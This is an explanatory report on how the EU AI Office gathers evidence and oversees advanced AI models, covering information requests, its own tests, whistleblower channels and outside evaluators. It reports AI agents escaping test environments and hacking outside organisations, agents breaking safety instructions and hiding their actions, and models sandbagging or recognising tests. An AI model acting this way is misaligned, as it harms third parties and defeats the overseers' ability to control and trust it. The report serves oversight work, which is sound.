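The Commission first sends the company its preliminary findings. The company can then see every document the findings mention, with confidential passages redacted. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may normally read the whole file unredacted, but they may not show it to the company. If one of them takes a job with the company or a competitor during the investigation or within three years of its end, both that person and the company must inform the Commission.

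A company can submit up to 50 pages of 4,700 characters each. That is about 235,000 characters, or nearly 40,000 words, and annexes with supporting evidence do not count towards the limit. CCIA Europe complained that 50 pages might be too few for a complex case, but BSA's request for an oral hearing had more merit. Officials and engineers can easily misunderstand each other about how someone ran a test, and an hour of questions might clear that up even when a long exchange of documents would not.

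The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. The five years start again whenever it requests information or access, invites the company to a structured dialogue or opens proceedings, up to a limit of ten years. If a breach ended on 1 September 2026 and the Office asked for documents on 1 September 2029, the Commission would have until 1 September 2034. Further requests could extend this to 1 September 2036 at the latest, not counting time spent in court. The evidence may not last that long, since a company could retire the model or lose the staff who tested it.

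### What the Office can learn from its own test

Company A's study of novices could not be compared directly with Company B's exam scores, and a request for information under Article 91 would not change that. Under Article 92, the Office could give Company A's model the same 200 laboratory questions that Company B used, with the same search tools and ten attempts per question. Because the two models are equally capable, Company A's would also score about 66%, above the specialists' 60%. Officials would then know that Company A's report was reassuring because of the test it chose.

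An evaluation can also test for a danger that the company never considered. If Company A never tested whether its model could help a small trained group, the company has no record to hand over, and the Office would have to run that test itself.

A test that finds a danger is much stronger evidence than one that finds nothing. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one of every 500 attempts to get around its safeguards. Testers who made 300 attempts would have a 45% chance of seeing this at least once, and they would need about 1,500 attempts for a 95% chance. A determined attacker with automated tools could make many more. The evaluation rules set no minimum length for a test, although Uuk had asked for one that reflects the model's complexity and risk. The Office should at least match the 20 business days that the Code suggests for companies, and publish how much effort it made whenever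 it reports finding no danger.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Uuk cites METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, in which METR warned that its method was "not robust to sandbagging" and that it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. Officials with deeper access could look for signs in the model's internal activity that it has detected a test, or train it further on the task and see whether its score jumps. They could also make the test look more like ordinary use. These methods may all fail with a capable enough model, so a low score should never be the Office's only reason to consider a model safe.

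The Office's power to test models that a company uses only internally is much less certain. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A helpful-only version of a product already on sale should fall within Article 92, because it is a version of the same model. An unreleased successor might not, even if hundreds of employees use it every day. The question already matters for the requests that the Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026 after their agents had hacked other companies. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those cases (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*), and the EU was still assessing the companies' replies in early December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

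If the exclusion does cover such models, the law has a serious gap, because an internal model can cause harm without reaching a customer. The EU could close this gap by extending Articles 91 and 92 to any model above the systemic-risk threshold that a provider uses internally, whether or not the provider plans to sell it.

### Stronger powers over products

The Office has more power over some AI products than over the models inside them. When a company makes both the product and the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the European Union's Digital Omnibus generally lets officials enter its premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal its offices during an inspection. They can also order the company to keep data they may need.

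The Office can add a penalty for each day that a company resists, up to 5% of its average daily turnover. After 219 days at that rate, the penalties would reach 3% of annual turnover, the most the Commission can fine a provider over a model. The evaluation rules mention daily penalties for models too, but they do not specify when the Commission may impose them or their maximum. Uuk had pointed out this gap in the draft. A rich company that wanted to keep a model secret might accept a single fine, but it would find a penalty that grew every day harder to ignore.

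The Office may use what it collects in a product inspection for any purpose under the AI Act, so evidence from inspecting a chatbot could apparently support a case about the model behind it. But the inspection must concern the product, and officials can enter only premises in the EU. If a company trains and tests its models in California, the servers holding the most useful records and the staff who ran the tests may all be outside the EU.

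### Reports that bypass the company's management

A formal request works best when officials know what to ask for, and people inside or close to a company can often tell them. The European Commission has opened three channels for such information and says it will treat what it receives as confidential.

| Channel | Who can use it | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Tool | People who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models | Possible violations of the AI Act |
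| Channel for downstream providers | Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model | Alleged infringements by the model's provider |
| Complaint Tool | Any person or organisation | Alleged infringements by providers of AI systems that the Office supervises |

The public tool covers AI systems, so a university researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a model might have no obvious place to report it. If the model's developer also sells it as a chatbot, the researcher could complain about the chatbot. If the model is available only through other companies' products, the researcher would have to write to the Office or a member of the scientific panel. The Office could easily fix this by letting the public use the same form to complain about models.

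Companies that build on a model see how it behaves with real customers, and they may notice a failing safeguard before the developer does. But they depend on the developer. Uuk warned that a developer could retaliate by restricting a complainant's access, raising its prices or ending the service, and asked for an explicit rule to protect complainants' identities. The final text does not include one, but it does let these companies comment before the Commission closes a case that began with their complaint, although CCIA Europe opposed this. A small firm with one supplier may still decide that complaining is not worth the risk.

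Under the evaluation rules, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for proceedings, including a whistleblower, agrees that the Commission may grant access to them as part of the file. The Commission can black out confidential details in the company's copy and, in exceptional cases, withhold a document entirely. Even so, if only three employees had ever seen a document, the company's outside lawyers could work out who supplied it.

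The Office can reduce that risk by using a tip only as a lead and getting its evidence from the company. If an employee reports that the company left a failed biological test out of its Model Report, officials could ask under Article 91 for the results of every biological test the company ran that quarter. The company would have to produce them or risk a fine for an incomplete answer, and the Commission could build its case on those results without citing the employee's documents.

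## What happened when the AI Office first questioned OpenAI and Anthropic?

OpenAI and Anthropic are the first companies known to have faced formal questions about specific incidents. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that can act on a computer by itself) escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. An Anthropic model under test gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI disclosed its breach in July, shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

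### Two rounds of requests

The AI Office almost certainly sent two sets of requests, although some press reports describe only one. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first round to 24 August and gives its title as "Simple request for information". That week, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about security. She said others had not, because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months. She named no companies, so it is unclear whether this round included OpenAI and Anthropic.

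The Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), which carries a Reuters interview, says instead that more than 30 companies received the safety requests. Euractiv's version is probably right, since it quotes Virkkunen explaining why only some providers got the safety questions. Reuters also reports that Chinese companies received requests.

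The second round concerned the incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the Office documents that it judged insufficient, according to Euronews reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Neither the Office nor the companies have said publicly what was missing. Formal requests followed in October.

Virkkunen's two October speeches mostly described the first round of requests, and neither named a company. On 9 October she told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, as Constantin reports. On 14 October, in Dublin, she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic the same day.

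The Office raised those three subjects in August, more than six weeks before the panel's special meeting. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* can therefore hardly be right that the Office was following the panel's advice when it asked about them. The European Commission credits the panel only with questions for the requests about the incidents, which members contributed after 9 October. If Euronews was right that these requests had gone out by 14 October, members had at most five days to contribute, unless the Office sent more questions later. The Commission has not said publicly which questions were theirs.

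| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach | Company statement |
| 24 August | The Office sends general requests to some leading developers | Virkkunen interview; exact date from Mätzler |
| 9 October | Virkkunen addresses the scientific panel | Official speech |
| By 14 October | The Office judges the voluntary documents insufficient | Press report |
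| 14 October | Virkkunen speaks about the requests in Dublin | Official speech |
| October | The Office sends OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents | Commission confirms the requests; month from press |
| 25 November | The Commission summarises its questions about the incidents | Official statement |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports plans for formal investigations | Press report with unnamed sources |

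### What the Office asked

The requests are confidential, but Virkkunen and the Commission have described the topics they cover. Even a familiar question can produce better evidence than a voluntary statement when it is backed by the threat of a fine.

| Round | Subject | What a formal answer could establish |
|---|---|---|
| August | Protection of the model against theft by people or AI | Which digital and physical safeguards existed on a given date |
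| August | Whether models run in environments they cannot break out of | A definite claim that officials can check against later incidents |
| August | Access for outside evaluators | What the evaluators could not see or test |
| August | Response to outside safety recommendations | Which recommendations the company rejected, and why |
| August | Monitoring of models after release | Whether the company would notice dangerous use |
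| October | Every instance in which a model breached containment | The number of known breaches, including those that never became public |
| October | Whether the breaches affected the EU | Who the European victims were, if there were any |
| October | Changes to risk assessment and to safety and security practices | What the company now thinks was inadequate |

The question about every breach is probably the most valuable, because a company can truthfully announce that its model entered three organisations without saying whether there were others. Punto Informatico links to a report that Anthropic had confirmed a fourth attack by its model Claude. Punto Informatico also reports that Virkkunen told the panel about losses of control at Google DeepMind, Meta and organisations that evaluate models. A victim may notice an intrusion and make it public, but only the company is likely to know about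 an agent that left its test environment without doing damage.

Even a complete answer covers only the breaches that the company detected. The Office should ask how the company learned of each one. If most of the reports came from victims, the company's own monitoring has probably missed others. The request also needs to define "breached containment". One company might report 40 breaches because it counts every unauthorised connection to the internet, while another with a worse record reports three because it counts only attacks on outsiders.

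Each company's answer to the question about changes should show how it explains what went wrong. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which presents a United Nations expert brief on the Hugging Face breach, gives two explanations. The immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. The graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. A company that reports only a more secure test environment has addressed the first problem but not the second. Officials could then ask why its risk assessment had not changed.

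If OpenAI or Anthropic also received the August questions, the Office can compare that company's two sets of answers. A company that described its test environments as secure in September and listed several escapes in October would have to explain the difference. The Office can also check a company's account against records from Hugging Face and the other victims, if they are willing to share them. This would be the best check available, because the company does not control those records.

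None of the published subjects of the questions directly covers how long the companies test their models. This is surprising because *L’UE s’inquiète d’une course à l’IA au détriment de la sécurité* (2026), an AFP story in Noovo Info, quotes the complaint that global competition is so fierce that companies do not seem to spend enough time and resources on testing. Virkkunen told Reuters that regulators were giving companies guidance on how much time assessments need. Asking the companies how many working days they spent on each evaluation would show whether the complaint is fair.

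The form of the August request may have slowed the Office down. According to Euractiv, if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a new request, and the company risks a fine for not answering only after that. The Office should set short deadlines from the start when agents are attacking outside organisations, although two rounds of letters are tolerable for a question about copyright policy.

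### Does the Act cover a model that is still under test?

Article 3(63) of the Act excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from the definition of a general-purpose model. Article 2(8) also exempts "research, testing or development activity" before a model is placed on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions".

Some legal experts conclude that the Act applies only to models already on the market, and so not to these incidents. They have a strong textual argument, because the Act defines placing a model on the market as supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity". A company whose agent escapes from a test has not supplied the model to anyone.

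The Commission's side has given at least three answers, and they are not easy to reconcile:

- Virkkunen told Reuters that the Act covers a model's whole lifecycle.
- An unnamed Commission official told Euronews, as Punto Informatico reports, that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. They would become applicable if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face.
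- People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to Stanciuc.

The official's answer would create an odd rule, under which a company would have no duty to prevent an escape and would come under the Act only once it was too late to prevent one. That answer also conflicts with the third, because a company cannot break a rule on risk assessment when the rule does not apply. Virkkunen's answer avoids both problems but is hard to reconcile with the exemption.

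The Commission would do better to start with the models these companies sell. If the agent ran on a model that was already on the EU market, the exemption for research done before a model reaches the market would not cover it. Bot Mutiny describes Anthropic's model only as "recent", which does not establish whether it was on the market at the time. The Office should first ask for the exact version and its release date, because the answer might end the dispute.

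The Commission also has an argument if the company released the model later. Suppose a model escapes during a test in July and goes on sale in September. From September, its provider must comply with Article 55, which covers systemic risks from the model's development as well as its use. The escape is obvious evidence of such a risk, so a risk assessment that ignored it would be hard to defend. The breach would be the inadequate assessment of a model on the market, with the July escape as evidence. This is a better legal basis than treating the escape itself as a release.

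That argument fails for a model that the company never sells. The Commission could point to recital 97, which says that the duties should not apply to purely internal use if, among other things, people's rights are unaffected. It might argue that an agent no longer meets that condition once it enters an outside organisation's systems and reaches personal data. But a recital helps to interpret the law and cannot override an article. The exception for real-world testing helps even less, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system, run to gather data, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition.

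A company could also argue that a fine for conduct in July would be retroactive, because the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. The Commission would have a better case if it could show that the same failure continued after that date, which is another reason to ask about every breach and about when the company changed its practices.

OpenAI may already have weakened the argument that the Act does not apply. Euractiv's August article links to its earlier report that the company had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. A careful company might notify the regulator to be safe, so the notification is not an admission that the Act applies. But if OpenAI now argued that the Act had never applied, officials would reasonably ask why it had used the Act's procedure.

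The Office can ask questions without first winning this dispute. Both companies sell models in the EU, and officials need to know whether the people and methods that failed to contain a test model also protect the models they sell. The dispute matters much more if the Commission wants to impose a fine, because the company could then ask the EU courts to annul the decision.

### The replies and the planned investigations

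Both companies have answered the requests about the incidents, but neither they nor the Commission has published the answers. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Neither company immediately responded to Bloomberg's questions. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral had not immediately told Euractiv whether the Commission had contacted them.

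It is therefore too early to say whether the formal requests produced better evidence than the voluntary documents. Both companies replied, so the Office can get an answer even while lawyers dispute its authority, but the answers could still be vague or incomplete. A published summary of how many breaches there were and when each company detected them would be a useful sign that the evidence had improved.

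Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, according to people familiar with the matter. By early December the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against either company, although some headlines had already called the October requests an investigation.

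If the replies leave gaps, the Office could test the models itself. Testing would help it judge whether similar agents might escape again, but would not show what the companies knew in July or how quickly they reacted. Officials need the logs, internal messages and risk assessments from that time to establish those facts. The Office should ask both companies to preserve those records now, if it has not done so, because a formal investigation could last for years.

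## Who may evaluate a model independently, and with what access?

Outside evaluators can look for what a company has missed, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic could tell the AI Office only what they had noticed themselves. The Code of Practice makes these evaluators a normal part of assessing a model with systemic risk. They work by agreement with the company, unlike the experts whom the Commission can appoint under Article 92. The value of their results depends on how skilled they are, what the company lets them see and whether they are free to report unfavourable findings.

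### When the Code requires outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's text requires a signatory to have qualified independent evaluators test its model, in addition to running its own tests. This duty is part of the full risk assessment, which the signatory carries out before release and again when it has to update its Model Report. It applies to each systemic risk separately, so a model may need outside testing for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. The lighter tests that signatories run during development do not require outside evaluators, so a signatory's staff could use a model for months before anyone independent examines it.

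Evaluators need significant expertise in the risk they are assessing, experience in testing models and appropriate information security. If they need confidential information, they must also agree to protect it. The Code suggests a few ways to show competence, such as a PhD, a widely used test method or three years of relevant work. It also requires testing teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. A virologist may not know how to get a model to produce dangerous answers, and an engineer may not recognise them.

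### The two exceptions

Under the Code, a company can skip outside evaluation of a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and there must be no known difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, though the Code allows a negligible margin of error and minor gains in capability.

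This exception makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested. But the reference model may never have had an outside test. Any model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can be the reference model, provided the company knows it well and has no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable.

Small gains can also add up. Suppose a reference model answers 50% of the questions in a biology benchmark correctly, and each of the next six models scores one percentage point higher than the last. If the company compares each model only with its predecessor, every gain looks minor, but the sixth model scores 56%. The Office should ask the company to compare each new model with the last one that outsiders tested.

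If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or to complete the assessments it skipped. The Code does not require it to withdraw the newer model in the meantime, unless the company no longer considers the risks acceptable.

The other exception is for a company that searches early but fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify its use of the exception in the Model Report.

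This exception is easier to abuse, because the company sets the terms of the job. It could offer too little money or time, or insist on a confidentiality agreement that no serious evaluator would sign, and then truthfully report that it had failed to appoint anyone. Officials should ask to see the offer and the evaluators' replies.

### What evaluators may see, and how the Code protects them

The Code has separate rules for evaluators who test a model before release and those who study it afterwards.

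| Subject | Before release (Appendix 3.5) | After release (Measure 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluators | The company appoints them | The company selects an "adequate number" under published criteria |
| Model versions | Those the test needs, including a helpful-only version where appropriate | The most capable version on sale and the one with the fewest safeguards |
| Other information | As appropriate, the model's internal signals, relevant training data and past results | The model's written reasoning, if available |
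| Time | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | None fixed |
| Company's use of test records | No storage or analysis without the evaluators' permission | Only to assess and reduce systemic risk; no training on them without permission |
| Publication | Evaluators keep control, within existing confidentiality agreements | The company can normally delay it by no more than 30 business days |
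| Retaliation | No specific promise | No legal or technical retaliation if evaluators follow certain rules |

Access after release must be free of charge, but the company does not have to give it for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

Words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" let the company make the first decision about access. This matters because many evaluators still do "black-box" testing, in which they can only send prompts and read the answers. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) argues that outside assessments are indispensable because they bring independence, credibility and more varied methods. Evaluators who can see more of the model are less likely to miss a dangerous capability or report one that isn't there. For example, the training data may show that a model solved a difficult laboratory problem because it had memorised the answer.

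Wider access also increases the risk of leaks, so the Code requires background checks on contractors who could access the weights of an unreleased model. These checks are reasonable, but a company that starts them late could use up much of the time available for testing.

After release, evaluators are protected from retaliation if they follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities and do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. The promise not to retaliate would cover a lawsuit or a blocked account. It does not stop the company from giving next year's contract to someone else, and it probably does not help a researcher whose application the company rejected.

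Evaluators who test before release could delay a launch, so a company has more reason to pressure them. Yet they have no equivalent promise, and a confidentiality agreement may limit what they can publish. The next version of the Code should give them at least the same protection.

### How the rule became narrower

The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, had a separate commitment that would have required signatories to obtain independent assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations, before release, unless the model was sufficiently safe. The final Code moved this duty to an appendix and limited it to model evaluations. Signatories therefore do not have to ask outside evaluators whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

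Industry groups had objected to the requirement. CCIA Europe, the technology trade association, called the external risk assessments burdensome. Companies could also point to recital 114 of the AI Act, which mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate" and so seems to leave the choice open. That is a good argument against making external tests compulsory for everyone, but a weaker one against a voluntary Code, because a company can decline to sign and show compliance in another way.

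### The July 2026 workshop

The Code requires evaluators to be qualified and independent but provides no way to measure either. At an online workshop on 15 July 2026, the AI Office presented a proposal for measuring both.

The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June, gave individuals and organisations nine days to apply to the workshop. Applicants needed experience of high-quality evaluations of systemic risk, a strong record of published work on the governance of such evaluations, or both. Red teaming, uplift studies and tests that examine a model's internal workings counted as experience. Members of the Office's Network of Evaluators, which grew out of workshops in December 2024 and April 2025, could submit a shorter application if they showed a focus on the topic. The workshop did not cover the requirements for scientific panel members or for experts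 appointed under Article 92.

The Office chose 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them took part, according to the European Commission's event report. Officials proposed to score evaluators on two qualities:

- **Qualification:** expertise in the particular danger, and the skills to evaluate a model for it.
- **Independence:** freedom from the developer's financial, managerial or operational influence.

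Participants responded positively to the proposal overall, but they raised questions and concerns, suggested clarifications to the scoring system, and commented on the criteria for financial and management independence. These criteria are likely to be the most contentious, because evaluators with experience of the most advanced models have usually gained it by working with the companies that make them.

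The Office answered some points at the workshop and gave written replies in a report published on 21 October, 14 weeks after the workshop and 11 weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers began. A company that appointed an evaluator in September had to guess how officials would judge its choice. The Office describes the replies as its current views, which may change as the field develops.

The selection criteria favoured established evaluators, who know the most about the work but will also be scored under the system they discussed. They may, in good faith, overrate a long track record and make it harder for newcomers to qualify. The Office should also consult university groups and security firms that want to enter the field, particularly because a shortage of evaluators gives companies an excuse not to appoint one.

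A published scoring system would make that excuse harder to use. If officials had already scored several evaluators as qualified for biological risk, a company would have to explain why it could not appoint any of them. But the Office says it aims to develop and communicate "(parts of)" a system, so it may not publish all of the scoring.

### Scoring an evaluator paid by the developer

An imaginary firm tests Company A's model for biological risk. It has 20 employees and an annual income of €4 million, of which Company A pays €2.4 million. The table shows made-up marks out of five for this firm on the Office's criteria.

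| Criterion | What officials find | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the danger | Eight experienced biosecurity specialists | 5 |
| Evaluation skills | The firm designed a widely used test | 5 |
| Financial independence | Company A provides 60% of its income | 1 |
| Management independence | No shared owners or directors, but the founder left Company A last year | 3 |
| Operational independence | It uses Company A's computers but designs its own tests and writes its own conclusions | 4 |

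The firm scores 18 out of 25. A less experienced evaluator with no ties to Company A might get 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4, which also adds up to 18. Adding the marks would therefore let a firm offset financial dependence with excellent biologists. The Code does not allow that, because it requires independence on all three counts. The Office should set a minimum mark for each criterion, and this firm would fail the third criterion.

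Taking a developer's money should not by itself disqualify an evaluator. Under the Code, companies are to provide evaluators with computing budgets and engineering support, which implies that some support is compatible with independence. A better test is whether the evaluator could survive losing the client. If the imaginary firm's costs were €3.8 million, it would have only €1.6 million to cover them without Company A, and would probably have to dismiss more than half its staff. If Company A paid only €400,000, the firm would still have €3.6 million without it and could survive with modest cuts.

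EU audit law offers a rough benchmark. Under Regulation 537/2014, an auditor that receives more than 15% of its fees from one listed company, bank or insurer for three years in a row must discuss the threat to its independence with the client's audit committee. The imaginary firm is at four times that level. But AI evaluators would struggle to stay under 15%, since few developers make the most advanced models. Even an evaluator with five equal clients would get 20% of its income from each. The Office could start with a higher limit and lower it as the market grows.

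### What METR learned from inside access

The independent evaluator METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report is a useful example of what access can add. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend.

METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring, one of the company's main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

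METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The AI Office needs to know the reason because it affects how long the conclusion will hold. If a model is safe because it cannot do much damage, the next, more capable model may not be. A Model Report should therefore list a gain in capability among the conditions that would undermine the case for accepting the risk.

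Access to confidential material is not enough if an evaluator's methods are weak. In its review, METR could not determine whether the models were misaligned. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

Suppose a method reports low risk for 90% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones. If an official initially thought a model equally likely to be safe or dangerous, a low-risk result would raise their estimate of the chance that it was safe from 50% to only 60% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6)). A second evaluator using the same method might add almost no information, because it would probably make the same mistakes.

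The withheld examples also remain confidential, so other researchers cannot check METR's interpretation of them. Even so, the review gave the Office a reason to look closely at the monitoring, which Anthropic's conclusion alone had not done.

### Embedded evaluation

Some evaluators want to go further and work inside the company. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 defines embedded evaluation as giving qualified outsiders "employee-like access" to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The AI Office will hold an online workshop on the subject in January 2027.

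An ordinary evaluator might receive a nearly finished model and a month to test it, while an embedded one could follow the model through training, read about tests that the company abandoned and ask an engineer why. This access would help expose omissions from a Model Report and let outsiders examine models that the company uses internally and may never sell.

The Commission points applicants to three documents: a white paper by GovAI, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* by Apollo Research, and *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, a public letter from the AI Evaluator Forum. Apollo Research tests models itself, and the Forum represents organisations that do. Both know the practical problems well, but they also stand to gain from broad access and long contracts. GovAI is mainly a research organisation and has less at stake. Officials can check compliance with minimum conditions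 more easily than with principles, which leave more room for argument but adapt better to unusual cases.

The Office has not yet adopted its own rules. The table compares the Code's existing rules for pre-release tests with embedded evaluation as the Office describes it, and lists some of the questions for January.

| Subject | Ordinary evaluation under the Code | Embedded evaluation | Questions for January |
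|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The model, with technical details where appropriate | Internal models, systems, staff and documents | Should it include training data, incident records and advance notice of new training methods? |
| Duration | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | An extended period | Should it be continuous, fixed-term or periodic? |
| Publication | Evaluators keep control, within confidentiality agreements | No settled rule | May evaluators publish their terms, their findings and any refusals of access? When may a company redact or delay a report? |
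| Independence | No financial, operational or management dependence | Evaluators must be independent and external | Are cooling-off periods and staff rotation also necessary? |
| Qualification | Expertise in the danger and in testing | Baseline criteria from the July workshop | How should confidential work count, and who should grade evaluators? |

The right to publish refusals of access may be the most valuable item here. If a company refused to give evaluators its incident records and they published the refusal, the Office could demand the records under Article 91. This would also help resolve disputes over the scope of an assessment, another of the workshop's questions. Evaluators would not have to persuade the company themselves, since officials could decide whether the missing material mattered.

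Periodic visits would probably suit most companies better than a permanent presence. A team could spend two months inside the company before each major release and return at short notice after a serious incident. It would see less than a permanent team, but the same evaluators could cover several developers and would depend less on any one of them. The case for continuous access is stronger for loss-of-control risks, because they can arise during training or internal use, long before a release.

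Public grades for evaluators would help companies choose between them, but the Office should be careful about awarding them itself. If it gave an evaluator top marks and the evaluator then missed a serious danger, officials would have a reason to play down the mistake. Confidentiality is another difficulty, because an evaluator may be unable to show anyone its best reports. Developers could let the Office read them, but they might agree only for evaluators they liked.

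The Office will select participants based on written proposals, which it will combine into one document that participants can comment on before the workshop. It particularly wants to hear from people who have carried out embedded evaluations, plan to do so soon or have published proposals. The discussion will also draw on developers' views.

The Code requires evaluations that are at least "state of the art", though it does not currently require embedded evaluation. The Office wants the workshop to establish the state of the art in embedded evaluation. If several leading developers host embedded teams and the teams find problems that ordinary tests miss, a signatory that refuses to host one may eventually have to explain why its own methods are good enough. Anthropic committed in 2026 to hosting outside evaluators, so there should soon be some evidence on whether embedded teams find such problems.

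### Hungary's proposal for EU teams

Hungary published an informal discussion paper in October proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts, according to Bede (2026) in *Tanács Zoltán*. The experts could join while a company was still developing and testing a model, assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or even stop the model's development.

Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's science and technology minister, defended the idea on 1 December before a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels. He said that voluntary promises by companies were not enough and that Europe would be more effective acting together than country by country. He also pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for independent outside experts to take part in development and testing.

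The proposal has a clear advantage over private contracts if the EU chooses and pays the team, because a developer could not pick the friendliest evaluators or drop them after a critical report. But the plan would almost certainly need new legislation. Lawyers already dispute whether the AI Act covers models still being tested, and a power to stop their development goes well beyond asking questions about them. Most leading laboratories are also outside the EU, and European officials have no right to enter them. The EU could make hosting a team a condition of selling models in Europe, although the American government might well object.

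The power to stop a project could also make the evaluation team worse at gathering evidence, because engineers may speak less openly to someone who can halt two years of their work than to someone who will only write a report. The EU could reduce this problem by having the team assess the model and letting the Commission decide whether to stop the project, though staff would still be careful.

Staffing would also be difficult. Placing teams of eight at five developers would take 40 experts, or 40% of the staff that the chairs of the safety chapter wanted for the whole AI Safety unit. The EU would be competing for these people with the developers, who can pay far more.

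Martino Lena raises a different objection, that access is necessary but insufficient because the Office enforces rules using definitions that developers have partly written. A team inside Company A would quickly learn that the company's biological test covered only lone novices, but would still need an agreed standard to show that this choice was wrong. The objection is correct, but it is a reason to develop common tests alongside better access, not to delay access.

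### Dependence on money and access

An evaluator who accepts no fees can still depend on a developer, because only the developer can supply its unreleased models. Suppose the evaluator publishes a harsh report and then receives the next model three days before launch instead of four weeks. The developer can blame a tight schedule, and the evaluator may never know whether the report was the reason. An evaluator whose reputation rests on early access therefore has a strong incentive to soften its criticism. The Office's scoring system should treat reliance on access as a form of operational dependence.

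After a year of working alongside a company's staff, embedded evaluators may also come to share its assumptions or hope for a job there. A cooling-off period before they could join the company would help with the job incentive. Rotation would help keep them from adopting the company's assumptions, but new evaluators need time to learn how the company works, so the whole team should not leave at once. In a team of six, two people could be replaced every six months, each after serving 18 months, so that four always have at least half a year's experience.

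The best way to keep evaluators from favoring the developers who pay them is to separate paying for an evaluation from choosing who does it. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a body they do not control could assign evaluators and set their fees. An evaluator would then have no reason to please a particular client. It might try to please the body running the fund instead, but that is less dangerous as long as the body has no model to sell. Making such a fund compulsory would probably require legislation, but several signatories could start one voluntarily.

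The Office should ask every evaluator now for the direct report on access that the Code allows, including the dates, the model versions and any requests the company refused. If an evaluator criticised one model in March and got half as much time with the next in September, the Office could ask the company why.

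## Who gets to see the evidence?

Most of what companies and evaluators tell the AI Office stays inside the Office. The AI Act requires officials to protect confidential information, so outsiders depend mainly on what companies publish about their own models. Expert advice on how to follow the rules is much easier to find than the evidence companies and evaluators give the Office.

| Who | What they can see | Main limits |
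|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports, plus what it obtains through formal requests and evaluations | Must protect confidential information |
| Panel members on a task | A provider's answers to questions asked for that task | Only the rapporteur and two contributors, for a limited time |
| National authorities | A model's technical documentation, through the Office | Only if strictly necessary for their own supervision |
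| Companies that build on the model | Information about its capabilities and limits | Must keep it confidential |
| Other model providers | Published material and, for signatories that join, Taskforce discussions | No right to see a competitor's reports |
| Researchers | Published material; some may also test a model after release | No right to see the provider's documents |
| The public | Summaries of training content, Frameworks and Model Reports, and official guidance | Companies may remove sensitive parts |

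### What Article 78 protects

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act, including outside experts, to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information. They must also protect public security, legal proceedings, and the Act's own inspections and audits. The Code's Transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) applies the same duty to everyone who receives information from a provider's Model Documentation Form, including companies that build on the model.

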